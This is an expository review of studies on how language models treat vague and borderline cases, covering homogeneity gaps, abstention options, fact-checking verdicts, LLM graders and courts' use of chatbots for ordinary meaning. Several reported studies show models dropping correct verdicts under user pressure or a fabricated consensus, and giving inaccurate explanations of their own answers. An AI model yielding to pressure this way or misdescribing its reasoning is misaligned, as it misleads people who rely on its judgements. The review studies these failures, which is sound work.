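Suppose a model answers "no" to "Is a man of 180 cm tall?" The answer may mean that "he is tall" is false, as it would be for a man of 150 cm, or only that it is not true. An epistemicist sees no difference between the two, but anyone who believes in truth-value gaps thinks a sentence about a borderline case can be not true without being false. Repeating the question doesn't show which of the two a "no" means.

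Asking about the negation as well helps distinguish a false sentence from one that is neither true nor false. If "he is tall" is false, the model should answer "yes" to "Is he not tall?" If neither "he is tall" nor "he is not tall" is true, it should answer "no" to both questions. But a model that answers "no" to both may be treating both sentences as neither true nor false, or it may be treating both as false because it takes "not tall" to mean something stronger, such as "short". Allowing the answer "neither" separates these possibilities.

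### Three of five patients

Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026), in *Neither True nor False*, combined the two methods, using sentences about groups instead of vague predicates. Suppose five patients took a drug and three improved. Neither "The patients improved" nor "The patients didn't improve" is true, because some improved and others didn't. Linguists call this a homogeneity gap. Adding "all" removes the gap, so "All the patients improved" is false and "Not all the patients improved" is true.

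One explanation of the gap works like supervaluationism. "The patients improved" could mean that at least one improved or that all of them did. If three out of five improved, the first reading is true and the second is false, so the sentence is neither true nor false. Negating the two readings gives "none of them improved", which is false, and "not all of them improved", which is true, so the negated sentence is also neither. If all five had improved, both readings would be true and there would be no gap.

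The HomogeneityNLI test has 100 scenarios, each about a group of four to ten people or things. Each scenario has ten versions, for a total of 1,000 questions. In five versions, some members of the group have a property and others don't, and the questions ask about sentences with "the", "the … not", "all", "not all" and "some". The other five are controls in which every member has the property or none does. The possible answers are "True", "False" and "Neither".

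The test covered seven open instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5, DeepSeek, Gemma 2, GLM-4 and Yi-1.5. The table shows their answers about mixed groups as average percentages, for the prompt that only explained the three options.

| Sentence | True | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive ("The patients improved") | 13 | 47 | 40 |
| Negated ("The patients didn't improve") | 8 | 84 | 8 |

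On average, the models judged both sentences "neither" in only 5% of scenarios. Gemma 2 did best with 15%, and Mistral never judged both "neither". In 38% of scenarios, the models judged both sentences false. They had no trouble with the facts, since every model answered at least 96% of the "all" questions and 99% of the "not all" questions correctly.

The models would have looked much more like people if the only answers had been "yes" and "no". Depending on the model, they did not call either sentence true in 61% to 97% of scenarios. In an earlier experiment with two options, 23 of 25 adults usually rejected both sentences too. But when "neither" was also an option, the models mostly treated at least one of the sentences as false. Nakshbandi and colleagues call this a bivalence bias, after the principle that every sentence is either true or false. They cite evidence that adults often judge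 such sentences neither completely true nor completely false, but they didn't give people the HomogeneityNLI questions, so we don't know how people would score on them.

### Rules, reasoning and lists

Nakshbandi and colleagues tried three other prompts. One stated the rule for plural sentences, including that both are neither true nor false of a mixed group. Another asked the model to reason step by step, and the last asked it to go through the group member by member before answering. These are the average percentages of scenarios in which the models gave the same verdict on both sentences:

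| Prompt | Both "neither" | Both "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | 5 | 38 |
| With the rule | 11 | 53 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1 | 55 |
| Listing the members | 14 | 32 |

The rule almost stated the answer, but it substantially helped only Yi-1.5, which recognised the gap in 56% of scenarios, up from 1%. The average for the other models fell from 5% to 3%. Llama-3.1 judged both sentences false in 99% of scenarios, up from 54%.

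With step-by-step reasoning, no model recognised the gap in more than 3% of scenarios. The models seem to have missed it because they restated the sentence as a claim about every member of the group, which a single exception refutes. When they judged the positive sentence false, 92% of their explanations restated it using "all", "every" or "each". The prompt may have encouraged this, because it instructed the models to work out whether all, some or none of the group had the property. A model's written explanation also may not reflect what produced its answer.

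Listing the members gave the best average but caused new mistakes. Llama-3.1 recognised the gap in 29% of scenarios, up from 2%, but its accuracy on the control questions with "the" fell from 100% to 79%. DeepSeek answered all four of those controls correctly in only 10 of the 100 scenarios.

Nakshbandi and colleagues conclude that the models correctly identify when each sentence is true but wrongly treat "not true" as "false". A more charitable interpretation is that a model may take the positive sentence to mean that all the patients improved and the negated one to mean that none did. Both claims are false of a mixed group, so a model that reads the sentences this way can judge both false without contradicting itself. Its mistake would be using the English plural differently from most adults.

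The answer key is also debatable for 32 scenarios in which all but one member of the group had the property, because people often accept "the students passed the exam" despite an exception. The models called the positive sentence true in 25% of these cases, compared with 9% when the group was about evenly split. The key counts all these "true" answers as errors.

### What carries over to "tall"

A researcher can find the mixed groups in HomogeneityNLI by counting, but she can't find the borderline heights for "tall" that way, because "borderline case" has borderline cases of its own (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). There is therefore no answer key for the heights at which "neither" is correct. Epistemicists would say that it is never correct, so if a model never calls "he is tall" neither true nor false, its answers may reflect that view.

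Judging both "he is tall" and "he is not tall" false is harder to defend. Epistemicists hold that exactly one of them is false, and supervaluationists hold that neither is false of a borderline man. The only obvious justification is that the model takes "not tall" to mean "short". A researcher can check for this by also asking about "it is not the case that he is tall", since the form of the negation affected people's answers too.

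The label would also need to change. The prompts in HomogeneityNLI told models to answer "Neither" if the sentence was "neither clearly true nor clearly false". An epistemicist would give that answer about a borderline tall man, since she thinks it is unclear whether he is tall. A test of whether a model recognises a truth-value gap must offer separate options for "neither true nor false" and "true or false, but I don't know which", as Serchuk and colleagues did for their students.

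A researcher can reuse this method by asking about "tall" and "not tall" at each height, including some clear cases, and checking whether "neither" appears only between the clear cases. She should also try several prompts, because in HomogeneityNLI the prompt sometimes mattered more than the model. The scores come from small models from around 2024 and don't carry over to current frontier models, which are far more capable.

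### When the third option attracts too many answers

Models can also overuse a third option, unlike those in HomogeneityNLI, which used "neither" too little. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) on 1,000 logic problems. Each problem listed facts and asked whether a conclusion was true or false. Every problem had a definite answer, but when the prompt added "Unknown" as an option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points.

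The wording of the option hardly mattered. Models chose "Indeterminate", "I don't know", "Triangular" and "Cerulean" about as often as "Unknown". One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". In a test of vagueness, "indeterminate" and "I don't know" fit different theories. If a model also chooses them equally often in such a test, we can't tell from its choice which theory its judgements fit.

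Ling and colleagues argue that the models could often solve the problems they answered with "Unknown". When that option was removed, the models got about 66% of these problems right. But guessing would get 50% right, so a model could score 66% by solving only about a third of the problems and guessing on the rest. The models also chose "Unknown" more often on problems that needed more steps. So they chose it for some problems they could solve, but many of their "Unknown" answers probably reflected real difficulty.

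The models' explanations for answering "Unknown" were unreliable. When they were prompted to choose between being unable to solve the problem themselves and nobody being able to solve it, their output gave the second reason at least 94.6% of the time. A model's statement that there is no fact about whether a man is tall may likewise reproduce the explanation that usually accompanies such answers.

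The effect may be weaker for "tall", because judging a man whose height is given requires no long deduction. It was also weaker in the larger instruction-tuned models of the Gemma 4 family. A researcher can check for it by offering the same options for men of 150 and 200 cm. If the model often answers "neither" about them too, its "neither" about the man of 180 cm is weak evidence that it treats him as a borderline case.

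### The middle verdict in frontier models

The closest evidence on frontier models comes from fact-checking. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, August 2026) reports verdicts from Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sonar Deep Research and Grok 4.5 on 997 claims. Users had submitted the claims to Lenz, a fact-checking company that Jordanov runs. The models could search the web and had to choose "True", "Mostly True", "Mixed", "Mostly False" or "False".

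The five models seldom chose "Mixed". Grok 4.5 did so for 3% of claims and Sonar Deep Research, which used it most, for 12%. They also rarely agreed on when to use it. All five chose "true" for 54% of the claims that at least three models called true, but all five chose "Mixed" for only 2 of the 30 claims that at least three called "Mixed". This is partly because "Mixed" lies between other verdicts, so a small difference in either direction produces a disagreement. The models' confidence was 9 or 10 out of 10 for 76% of all answers.

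However, the prompt defined "mixed" as having both accurate and inaccurate elements. A claim that gets a date right and a name wrong fits this definition without being borderline. Lenz had also rewritten the claims to remove ambiguous phrasing, which may have removed many vague claims. The study therefore doesn't show whether a frontier model would call a man of 180 cm a borderline case if it had the option.

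### Separate scores for truth and falsity

A researcher can also ask separately how true and how false a sentence is, without offering a list of verdicts. As with non-classical probabilities, answers that sum to less than 1 suggest a gap, and answers that sum to more than 1 suggest a contradiction.

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Breaking the Chains of Probability*, tried something similar using neutrosophic logic, which Smarandache invented. It gives each statement three independent scores from 0 to 1, for truth, indeterminacy and falsity. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, four OpenAI models that were already old when the experiment took place in April 2026. Each model scored five statements, five times each. The statements included a paradox and one about a moral dilemma.

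The statement representing vagueness, "John is 1.75 meters tall, therefore John is tall," received average scores of 0.562 for truth, 0.345 for indeterminacy and 0.242 for falsity. When a different prompt required the scores to add up to 1, truth fell to 0.450 and indeterminacy to 0.305. That leaves 0.245 for falsity, almost the same as before.

This item probably doesn't measure vagueness. The word "therefore" makes it an argument, and arguments are good or bad rather than true or false. A model might accept that John is tall but give a low score because his height alone doesn't prove it. Or it might give some credit because it has no reason to doubt the first half. The statement also doesn't say whether John is a man or a twelve-year-old boy, so some of the indeterminacy may come from missing information.

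There was also no clear case for comparison. Without the score for John at 195 cm, we can't tell whether 0.345 is a lot of indeterminacy or just what these models give to almost anything. A better test would specify that John is an adult man, ask only about "John is tall", and repeat the question at several heights.

The study's main result is that the three scores added up to more than 1 in 66% of all answers and in 60% of answers to the vagueness item. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache call this "hyper-truth" and compare it with the 50% rate they say random scores would produce. The correct rate is about 83%, because three random numbers between 0 and 1 add up to 1 or less only one time in six. The models therefore exceeded 1 less often than random scores would. A replication by Tony Mason with models from five other companies found a rate of 84%, almost exactly what random scores would give.

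A total above 1 needn't involve any conflict either. If a model gives 0.6 for truth, 0.4 for falsity and 0.3 for indeterminacy, the total is 1.3, even though truth and falsity add up to 1 as they would in ordinary probability. The sum of truth and falsity alone is more useful. It is about 0.80 for the item about John, which is below 1, as one would expect if there were a gap. It is about 1.08 for the claim that lying to save a life is both right and wrong. But there was only one item of each kind, and the prompt told the models that a statement can be partly true, partly false and partly indeterminate at once. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache acknowledge that the scores partly reflect the models' compliance with this format.

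They also attribute the usual limit to softmax, the calculation that makes a model's token probabilities add up to 1. But softmax limits the probabilities of the next token, not the numbers a model can write. The same models produced both restricted and unrestricted scores with the same softmax.

### Whether a single verdict does harm

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, argue that it matters outside the laboratory if models give single verdicts on open questions. Ambiguity collapse occurs when a model applies just one of a term's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the discussion people would normally have about the term. The paper explicitly includes vague terms, where it is unclear which side of a blurred boundary a case falls on.

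In 2023, a school district in Iowa had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts", and used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that the Bible is a borderline case. If a model answers "yes" or "no", the Bible is grouped with the clear cases, and nobody reading the list can see that it was a hard one. The librarians also lose a chance to discuss what the rule is for. The model's standard looks like a neutral reading of the words, although somebody else might reasonably have applied a different one.

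People also settle borderline cases, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models are different because one system answers a huge number of questions, users tend to treat its answer as final, and courts and other institutions usually give reasons and allow appeals. They don't find agreement between models reassuring, and think it might be worse than disagreement because it would hide the fact that there was anything to decide. A model could therefore be perfectly consistent and still do the harm they describe.

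Their argument is conceptual, and most of their examples show that people use models this way, rather than how much damage it does. The argument is also much stronger for "hate speech" than for "tall", since little usually depends on whether we call a man tall.

One objection to allowing "neither" is that many tasks need a verdict, such as deciding whether a book stays on the shelf. Jordanov and colleagues left out an "abstain" option partly because someone who wants a claim checked has no use for a refusal. Gur-Arieh and colleagues concede that models often have to choose one interpretation to be useful, and object only when the choice causes one of the harms they list.

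But the library can still get a decision when the model labels a book borderline. The model could label the Bible borderline, for example, and the people in the school district who are accountable for the decision could make a rule that borderline books stay.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) give a more practical reason to collect the fuller answer first. They study models that replace human raters in tasks such as deciding whether a comment is toxic. They suggest letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable, including both "yes" and "no", instead of making them choose one. A "maybe" option collects the same information if raters are told to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

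Suppose 40% of people think only "yes" is reasonable for a comment, 20% think only "no" is, and 40% would accept either. If they have to choose, the share who say "yes" is

0.4 + 0.4*g*,

where *g* is the chance that someone who would accept either answer picks "yes". If *g* is 0.25 for people, half of them say "yes". A model that accepts the same answers equally often, but has a *g* of 0.75, says "yes" 70% of the time. It looks 20 points out even though it agrees with people about the comment. Another model might never accept both answers and simply say "yes" half the time. It would match people's forced answers perfectly while missing that the comment is borderline for many of them.

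Mistakes of this kind can lead researchers to pick the wrong model. When Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models on rating the toxicity of online comments, the model that looked best by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one their method selected. In the final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, the usual method's choice performed as much as 31% worse. Their method can still produce a yes-or-no decision when a task needs one, but somebody has to choose a cut-off, such as removing a comment if at least half of raters would accept "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues describe that choice as a matter of policy.

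A model that gives only plain verdicts can sometimes still reveal borderline cases. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a proposal for content moderation in which a model judges each post under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system flags the post as borderline and sends it to the people who write the policy. This works only if the verdicts differ because the post is a hard case, not because the model is sensitive to wording that shouldn't matter.

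## Repeating and rewording the question

A model's verdict on whether a man is tall should change somewhere between 150 cm and 200 cm, but it is less clear that it should ever change when the case stays the same. People change their minds about borderline cases, as McCloskey and Glucksberg's students did about whether bookends are furniture, so some variation there is acceptable. But a model should not change its verdict on a clear case, or change any verdict because someone wrote "no or yes" instead of "yes or no".

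### Asking exactly the same question again

Most of the evidence on exact repetition comes from models that act as graders. Developers often have one model judge the output of others, for example by asking it which of two replies to a user is better. "Better", "helpful" and "toxic" are vague words, so the task resembles asking whether a man is tall. But the researchers did not select items for being borderline cases of these words, and many items have a right answer that the grader may miss.

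Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare 29 pairs of replies 50 times each. The flip rate is the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict. It averaged 13.3% for one model and 13.9% for the other, but few pairs were near the average. The medians were 4% and 6%, and the verdict never changed for about a third of the pairs. For each model, eight of the 29 pairs had flip rates above 20%. The highest rate was 56%, and a rate above 50% was possible only because the models could also call a tie.

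Yagubyan says that about one in seven verdicts would change on a second run. That is too low, because either run can go against the majority. If 14% of runs on an item do so, two runs will differ about 24% of the time (2*p*(1 − *p*)). Averaged over these items, the chance that two runs differ must be between 14% and 24%.

The two replies in each pair were closely matched, with average marks above 9 out of 10 when the models scored them separately, so many of the unstable items may have been near ties. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two replies between runs, so some of the changes may be due to the order. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the changes but did not eliminate them.

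Yagubyan recommends taking a majority vote over several runs. On average, 11 runs were enough for the vote to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. Voting is sensible if the runs are noisy attempts at a right answer, but it helps much less in a borderline case. If a model calls a man tall in 60% of runs, a vote over 11 runs will come out as "tall" only about 75% of the time, and it would take about 65 runs to reach 95%. Even then, the vote only shows which side of 50% the model is on, which is less informative than the 60% itself.

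Larger and newer models give more consistent verdicts. Researchers at Meta tested nine of them, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *Jagged Judges* (2026). The models judged, for example, whether a reply was safe, whether a statement was toxic and whether a person or an AI had written a text. The researchers repeated each question ten times, then ten more times with a different string of random characters added to the instructions, and presented a pair of opposing arguments in both orders. On average across these three checks, Claude Opus 4.6 changed 2% of its verdicts and the reasoning version of Grok-4.1, the least stable model, changed 9%.

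These rates are low, considering that the researchers picked items on which models were likely to be uncertain. But the temperature was 0 wherever the model allowed it, so their answers would probably vary more at the settings people normally use.

### Verdicts that repeat but depend on the order

A grader that always prefers the first of two replies will give the same verdict every time the same question is repeated. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) looked for this pattern in models released up to April 2026. They measured test-retest reliability, which is 1 for a model that always gives the same verdict on the same question. They also measured position bias, which is how far the share of verdicts for the first reply is from half. Every pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased grader would score 0 for position bias.

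The small model Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability of the 16 models that took both tests, at 0.992, but also the worst position bias, at 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash was similar, with a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. Other models were reliable with little position bias, such as Claude Opus 4.6, whose position bias was 0.004.

Swapping the replies also changed more verdicts on harder questions. The typical model changed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of pairs that people had ranked by preference, and 17% on JudgeBench, where one reply is objectively correct. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% to 38%. So a verdict can be unstable because the question is hard, even if nothing about the question is vague. Norman and colleagues switched off the models' written reasoning, and leaving it on might have helped with such questions.

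In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied a commercial service that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. When they reversed the order of 1,850 pairs, 95 verdicts (about 5%) changed and, encouragingly, only 3 of those had a confidence of 0.9 or more. GPT-6 Astra, a much more expensive model, was the most consistent of the graders they compared when the order changed.

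Verdicts on "tall" should follow the same pattern. Rewording the question might change the verdict on a man of 179 cm, to whom the model gives a 0.55 probability of being tall, but it shouldn't change the verdict on a man of 195 cm. Li and colleagues used only 48 examples to check exact repetition and a reworded grading instruction. Even if no verdict changed in a sample of that size, the result would be compatible with a true rate of change of up to about 6%.

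### Pushing back on a verdict

*Jagged Judges* also tested whether models kept their verdicts when a user disagreed. It used four scripted challenges: mild doubt, a counterargument, an appeal to expert authority, and a false claim that three independent reviewers had reached the opposite verdict. It repeated each challenge for up to ten turns. In another test, a second model read the exchange and wrote new arguments as the conversation continued.

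A model's consistency when a question was repeated did not predict whether it would keep its verdicts under pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent model when the researchers repeated the question, but it changed 44% of its verdicts under sustained pressure. After a single challenge, GPT-5 changed 32% of its verdicts and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 7%. Across the nine models, the scripted challenges changed 25% to 71% of verdicts, and the persuading model changed 62% to 91%.

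Some of this may be reasonable when the word is vague. If a user says that three reviewers consider a post harmless, that is evidence about how people apply the word "toxic", and the model can't detect that the user made it up. A contextualist might add that going along with the other speaker can legitimately move a word's boundary.

But the largest changes were on whether an AI had written a text, which is a question of fact, not a vague one. When challenged with the false consensus, models changed 71% of their yes-or-no verdicts on that question and only 25% of their verdicts on whether a statement was toxic. A model changing its verdict is therefore weak evidence that it treats the case as borderline.

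The researchers also report that most changes moved away from the correct label. This shows that the pressure wasn't helping, but the result may be less bad than it sounds. A model that starts out right on 80% of items and then changes verdicts at random will make, on average, four mistakes for every correction, because it has more right answers to lose.

The best cheap predictor of which verdicts would change was how far a panel of models agreed about the item in the first place.

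### Two phrases in an American court

Judges have started asking models about disputed words, which has produced better evidence on cases that people find hard. American judges often interpret a law or contract according to its "ordinary meaning", roughly what an ordinary speaker of English would take it to mean. In 2024, Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court consulted chatbots about two disputed phrases.

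In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a contractor's insurance covered his "landscaping" work, and the question was whether that included installing an in-ground trampoline. Newsom asked chatbots what "landscaping" ordinarily means and whether it includes installing such a trampoline. ChatGPT answered that installing one "can be considered a part of landscaping". In *United States v. Deleon*, the question was whether a robber who points a gun at someone without touching them has "physically restrained" them. Newsom asked GPT, Claude and Gemini for the ordinary meaning of the phrase ten times each, in a new conversation every time. Their answers tended to emphasise physical force or barriers.

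Newsom thought this useful because the models had learned from a vast range of ordinary writing. He also thought judges would find it harder to shop around among chatbots than among dictionaries if they published the questions and answers. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) dispute both points in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*.

They cite an experiment by Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert, who put Newsom's trampoline question to ChatGPT 100 times. It answered "yes" 68 times. It said 18 times that the work could be landscaping but not in the traditional sense, and 14 times that it could be landscaping under certain conditions. Two answers picked at random would fall into different categories 49% of the time.

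Waldon and colleagues describe these judgements as inconsistent, but they are less so than they look from the percentages, because all 100 answers allowed that installing a trampoline could be landscaping. About a third added a qualification, as is natural for a borderline case. If the researchers had forced each answer into "yes" or "no", the result would have depended heavily on how they sorted the qualified ones.

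Lee and Egbert also told ChatGPT that its "yes" was wrong, and it changed its answer. When they repeated the original question, it replied that landscaping typically does not include such work. Waldon and colleagues accept that no judge would publish an exchange like that, so they looked for rewordings that seem neutral.

They used Ministral 8B, a small open model. It answered Newsom's original questions much as his chatbots had. Asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, it answered that the work could be considered a form of landscaping, though "hardscaping" was more accurate. When they added "If not, what would you call it?", it answered that the work is not typically considered landscaping. For the other case, they asked what kinds of meanings people associate with "physically restrained". The model listed six, including a feeling of emotional or psychological restraint,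 whereas its answer to Newsom's wording had been about physical force.

Waldon and colleagues call these answers contradictory. That is debatable for the trampoline, since something can belong to a category without being typical of it. Hampton's subjects only just accepted sinks as kitchen utensils, and they might well have agreed both that a sink can be considered one and that it typically isn't. The added question also suggests that the answer might be "no", and asking for "kinds of meanings" implies there are several. A person might respond to these hints too. Still, a judge who received only one of the two answers could easily have been wrong about how settled the matter was.

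### Separating the effect of wording from chance

Waldon and colleagues generated only one answer to each wording, and they acknowledge that they can't say how typical each answer was. To show that the wording matters, a researcher has to find more disagreement between wordings than between repeats of the same wording.

Suppose a model says "yes" to one wording with probability *p*₁ and to another with probability *p*₂. If we sample one answer to each, they will differ with probability

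*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₁).

If a model answers "yes" to one wording with probability *p*₁ and to another with probability *p*₂, independent answers to the two wordings will disagree more often than two answers to the same wording do on average, by exactly (*p*₁ − *p*₂)². With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, answers to different wordings differ 50% of the time, but answers to the same wording differ 46% of the time. Someone who compared single answers would attribute the difference to the wording when it is nearly all chance. With 0.9 and 0.2, the figures are 74% and 25%, so the wording clearly has an effect.

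Waldon and colleagues recommend fixing the random seed, a number that makes the software draw the same tokens each time. This lets other people reproduce an answer exactly, which is valuable in court, but it doesn't make the model more consistent. If a model outputs "yes" with 68% of seeds, it still gives a different answer with the other 32%, and fixing one seed hides that variation.

### Nine wordings of 138 insurance claims

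Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, ran a much larger and more systematic test. They used 138 short scenarios that an earlier team, also led by Waldon, had based on real insurance policies. In one, a policy covers damage to a car and its accessories, and a minor accident damages a GPS navigation system in the car. The owner can claim only if the GPS counts as an "accessory".

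The researchers tested 15 models. Most were open base or instruction-tuned models from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The others were GPT-2, from 2019, and GPT-4. For each scenario, the researchers worded the question in nine equivalent ways and took the verdict from the model's probabilities for the first word of its answer. Because this method involves no sampling, the chance variation described above can't explain differences between wordings.

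The table gives the nine wordings for a policyholder called John. The last column shows the percentage of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario in which the verdict for that wording differed from the majority of the model's nine verdicts on the scenario.

| Wording | Answer that means "covered" | Against the majority (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | Yes | 9 |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | Yes | 13 |
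| Is John not covered? | No | 24 |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | Yes | 24 |
| A: not covered. B: covered. | B | 24 |
| A: covered. B: not covered. | A | 39 |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | Yes | 44 |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | No | 50 |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | No | 61 |

The model gave the same verdict on all nine wordings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations. Five of these were from GPT-4, three from the instruction-tuned Llama-8B and one from Ministral 8B.

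This looks dreadful, and for the models as a group it is. Nine tosses of a coin all come out the same way once in 256 attempts, or 0.4% of the time, and 9 out of 2,070 is also 0.4%. But unanimity over nine wordings is a harsh test, because one confusing question is enough to spoil it. It is more informative to look at how many of the nine verdicts matched. These are percentages of scenarios:

| Matching verdicts out of nine | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
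|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 49 | 33 | 14 | 4 | 0.4 |
| All 15 models | 31 | 34 | 27 | 7 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 7 | 41 | 46 | 4 |
| Llama-70B, instruction-tuned | 18 | 24 | 57 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama-1B, instruction-tuned | 93 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 gave eight or nine matching verdicts on 68 of the 138 scenarios, compared with about 5 expected from coin tossing. Its verdicts clearly depended on the scenario, although one or two wordings usually changed them. One likely cause is the question "Do you disagree that John is not covered?", for which GPT-4 gave very different probabilities than for the plain question.

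The smallest Llama model did worse than chance, and the table of wordings suggests why. A model that ignored the scenario and always answered "yes", or "A" when there are lettered options, would give the verdict "covered" on five wordings and "not covered" on the other four, as the middle column shows. We would therefore expect a model with a fixed preference for certain answer words to split five to four on nearly every scenario. This is an extreme form of the yes-no bias that Huang described for moral judgements.

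Word bias also helps explain the results for bigger models. When the researchers changed "Do you agree that John is covered?" to "Do you agree that John is not covered?", the share of scenarios in which the instruction-tuned Llama-70B judged John covered shifted by 46 percentage points. If rewording had only changed verdicts in borderline cases, some would have moved towards "covered" and others away from it, so the share would have changed much less.

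### How fair the wordings are

People would probably find some of these questions hard too. Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge this about "Do you disagree that John is not covered?", which makes the reader keep track of two negatives. The people in the earlier study answered only a plain question, so there is no human score for the nine wordings. People might score lower than one would hope, since Serchuk and colleagues' students often gave different verdicts on two ways of negating the same sentence.

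Purushothama and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the four wordings whose answers most often differed from the majority. The models gave the same answer to all five remaining wordings in 33% of cases, compared with the 6% expected from coin tossing. This is a fairer measure of how they handle simple questions, but it is still poor. Two of the nine wordings differ only in whether "yes" or "no" comes first, and a reader should answer both the same way.

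A model can also be consistent because it gives the same answer whatever the scenario. When the researchers used the plain yes-or-no wording, three models gave the same verdict on all 138 scenarios. One of them, the instruction-tuned Llama-8B, always answered "not covered". Yet it gave eight or nine matching verdicts on 34 scenarios, more than any model except GPT-4. Its consistency is therefore very little evidence of good judgement, and a rewording test can't reveal this unless it includes some scenarios that are clearly covered and some that clearly aren't.

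GPT-4's inconsistency would be easier to excuse if it occurred on the scenarios that divide people. A researcher could check this by comparing the number of matching verdicts on each scenario with the human votes. Purushothama and colleagues have published their results and code, so this wouldn't require new experiments.

### What people said about the same claims

More than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States judged the scenarios in the earlier study, choosing "yes", "no" or "can't decide". Each scenario received about 30 verdicts. In 84 of the 138 scenarios, most people said the policyholder was covered.

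For each model and wording, Purushothama and colleagues subtracted the probability of "not covered" from the probability of "covered", which gives a number from −1 to 1. They then fitted a straight line that predicts the share of people who said "covered" from this number. They measured the fit with R², the proportion of the variation in that share that the line accounts for.

GPT-4 fitted people's judgements best, with an R² of 0.60 for the plain yes-or-no question. The instruction-tuned Llama-70B reached 0.52 with the same wording. No other model got above 0.27 with any wording. The fit also depended on the wording, and with some negative wordings the larger Llama's probabilities rose as people's shares fell.

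A good fit doesn't show that a model is calibrated to human judgement, since R² stays the same if all the probabilities are too extreme, as GPT-4's were. A perfect match would give a line with a slope of 0.5, so that the predicted share of people who said "covered" rose from 0 to 1 as the difference rose from −1 to 1. GPT-4's slope was 0.26. From that slope and the point where the line crosses 50%, we can calculate that the line predicts about 83% of people saying "covered" when GPT-4 was certain of "covered", and about 30% when it was certain of "not covered".

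The researchers also used the line to set a threshold for each model, and predicted a majority for "covered" whenever the model's difference was above it. With GPT-4, these predictions were correct for 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% when always predicting "covered". The researchers consider a method that is wrong about one scenario in six too unreliable for a court.

That figure makes GPT-4 look better than it is, because the researchers set the threshold using the same votes they were trying to predict. But it also counts scenarios on which people were almost evenly divided. If 55% of the public would say "covered", a sample of 30 people will quite often not have a majority for it, and missing that result is hardly the model's fault. Errors matter far more on scenarios where people largely agree.

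Purushothama and colleagues give one example of that kind. Belinda's home insurance covers damage from a sudden flow of water "from an internal source, such as a burst pipe". She fills her bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in it, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17% of people did.

This disagreement may not be about what the words mean. For GPT-4, the researchers had added an instruction to the original scenario to consider only how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", so people may have been answering a broader question than GPT-4 was. A bathtub inside the house is surely an internal source, and the obvious reason to reject the claim is that paint isn't water. But the researchers still asked GPT-4 at the end whether Belinda was covered, and a careful reader would have noticed the paint.

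### Five contracts reworded 2,000 times

Jonathan Choi took the opposite approach in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), using few cases and many wordings. He had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 rewordings of each of five contract disputes, then compared the probabilities that models gave to the two possible answers. He concluded that the models were too sensitive to wording for judges to rely on them.

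*Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which defends using models to interpret contracts, draws a different conclusion from Choi's figures. It calculates that GPT-4.1's verdict changed on at most 1.8% of the rewordings of one dispute, at most 3.0% of another and 2–9% of a third, but on 28–52% of a fourth and 31–47% of a fifth.

Both sides can be right, since GPT-4.1 was consistent on three disputes and close to 50/50 on two, much as Yagubyan's models were consistent on most items and erratic on a few. A good judge of a vague word might behave this way, provided that the two unstable disputes are the ones that people disagree about. Five disputes are too few to tell, especially as all of them came from appeals and so were already hard enough to litigate.

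Choi's rewordings may also have changed the meaning of the questions. Purushothama and colleagues note that Claude rewrote the whole scenario, including the disputed term, and that some of the changes were substantial. If a contract says "accessory" in one version and "fitting" in another, a model can give different verdicts without being inconsistent. The nine wordings that Purushothama and colleagues use avoid this problem by leaving the scenario unchanged, but they include the awkward negatives. Neither method produces a large set of questions that are all natural and certain to have the same meaning.

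Kieffaber et al. (2025) also replied to Choi in *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead*. They agree that language models are bad judges, and offer a competing product that they built, a classifier called Arbitrus. They report that it was perfectly consistent on a smaller version of Choi's test, which they call the defining test for a judge.

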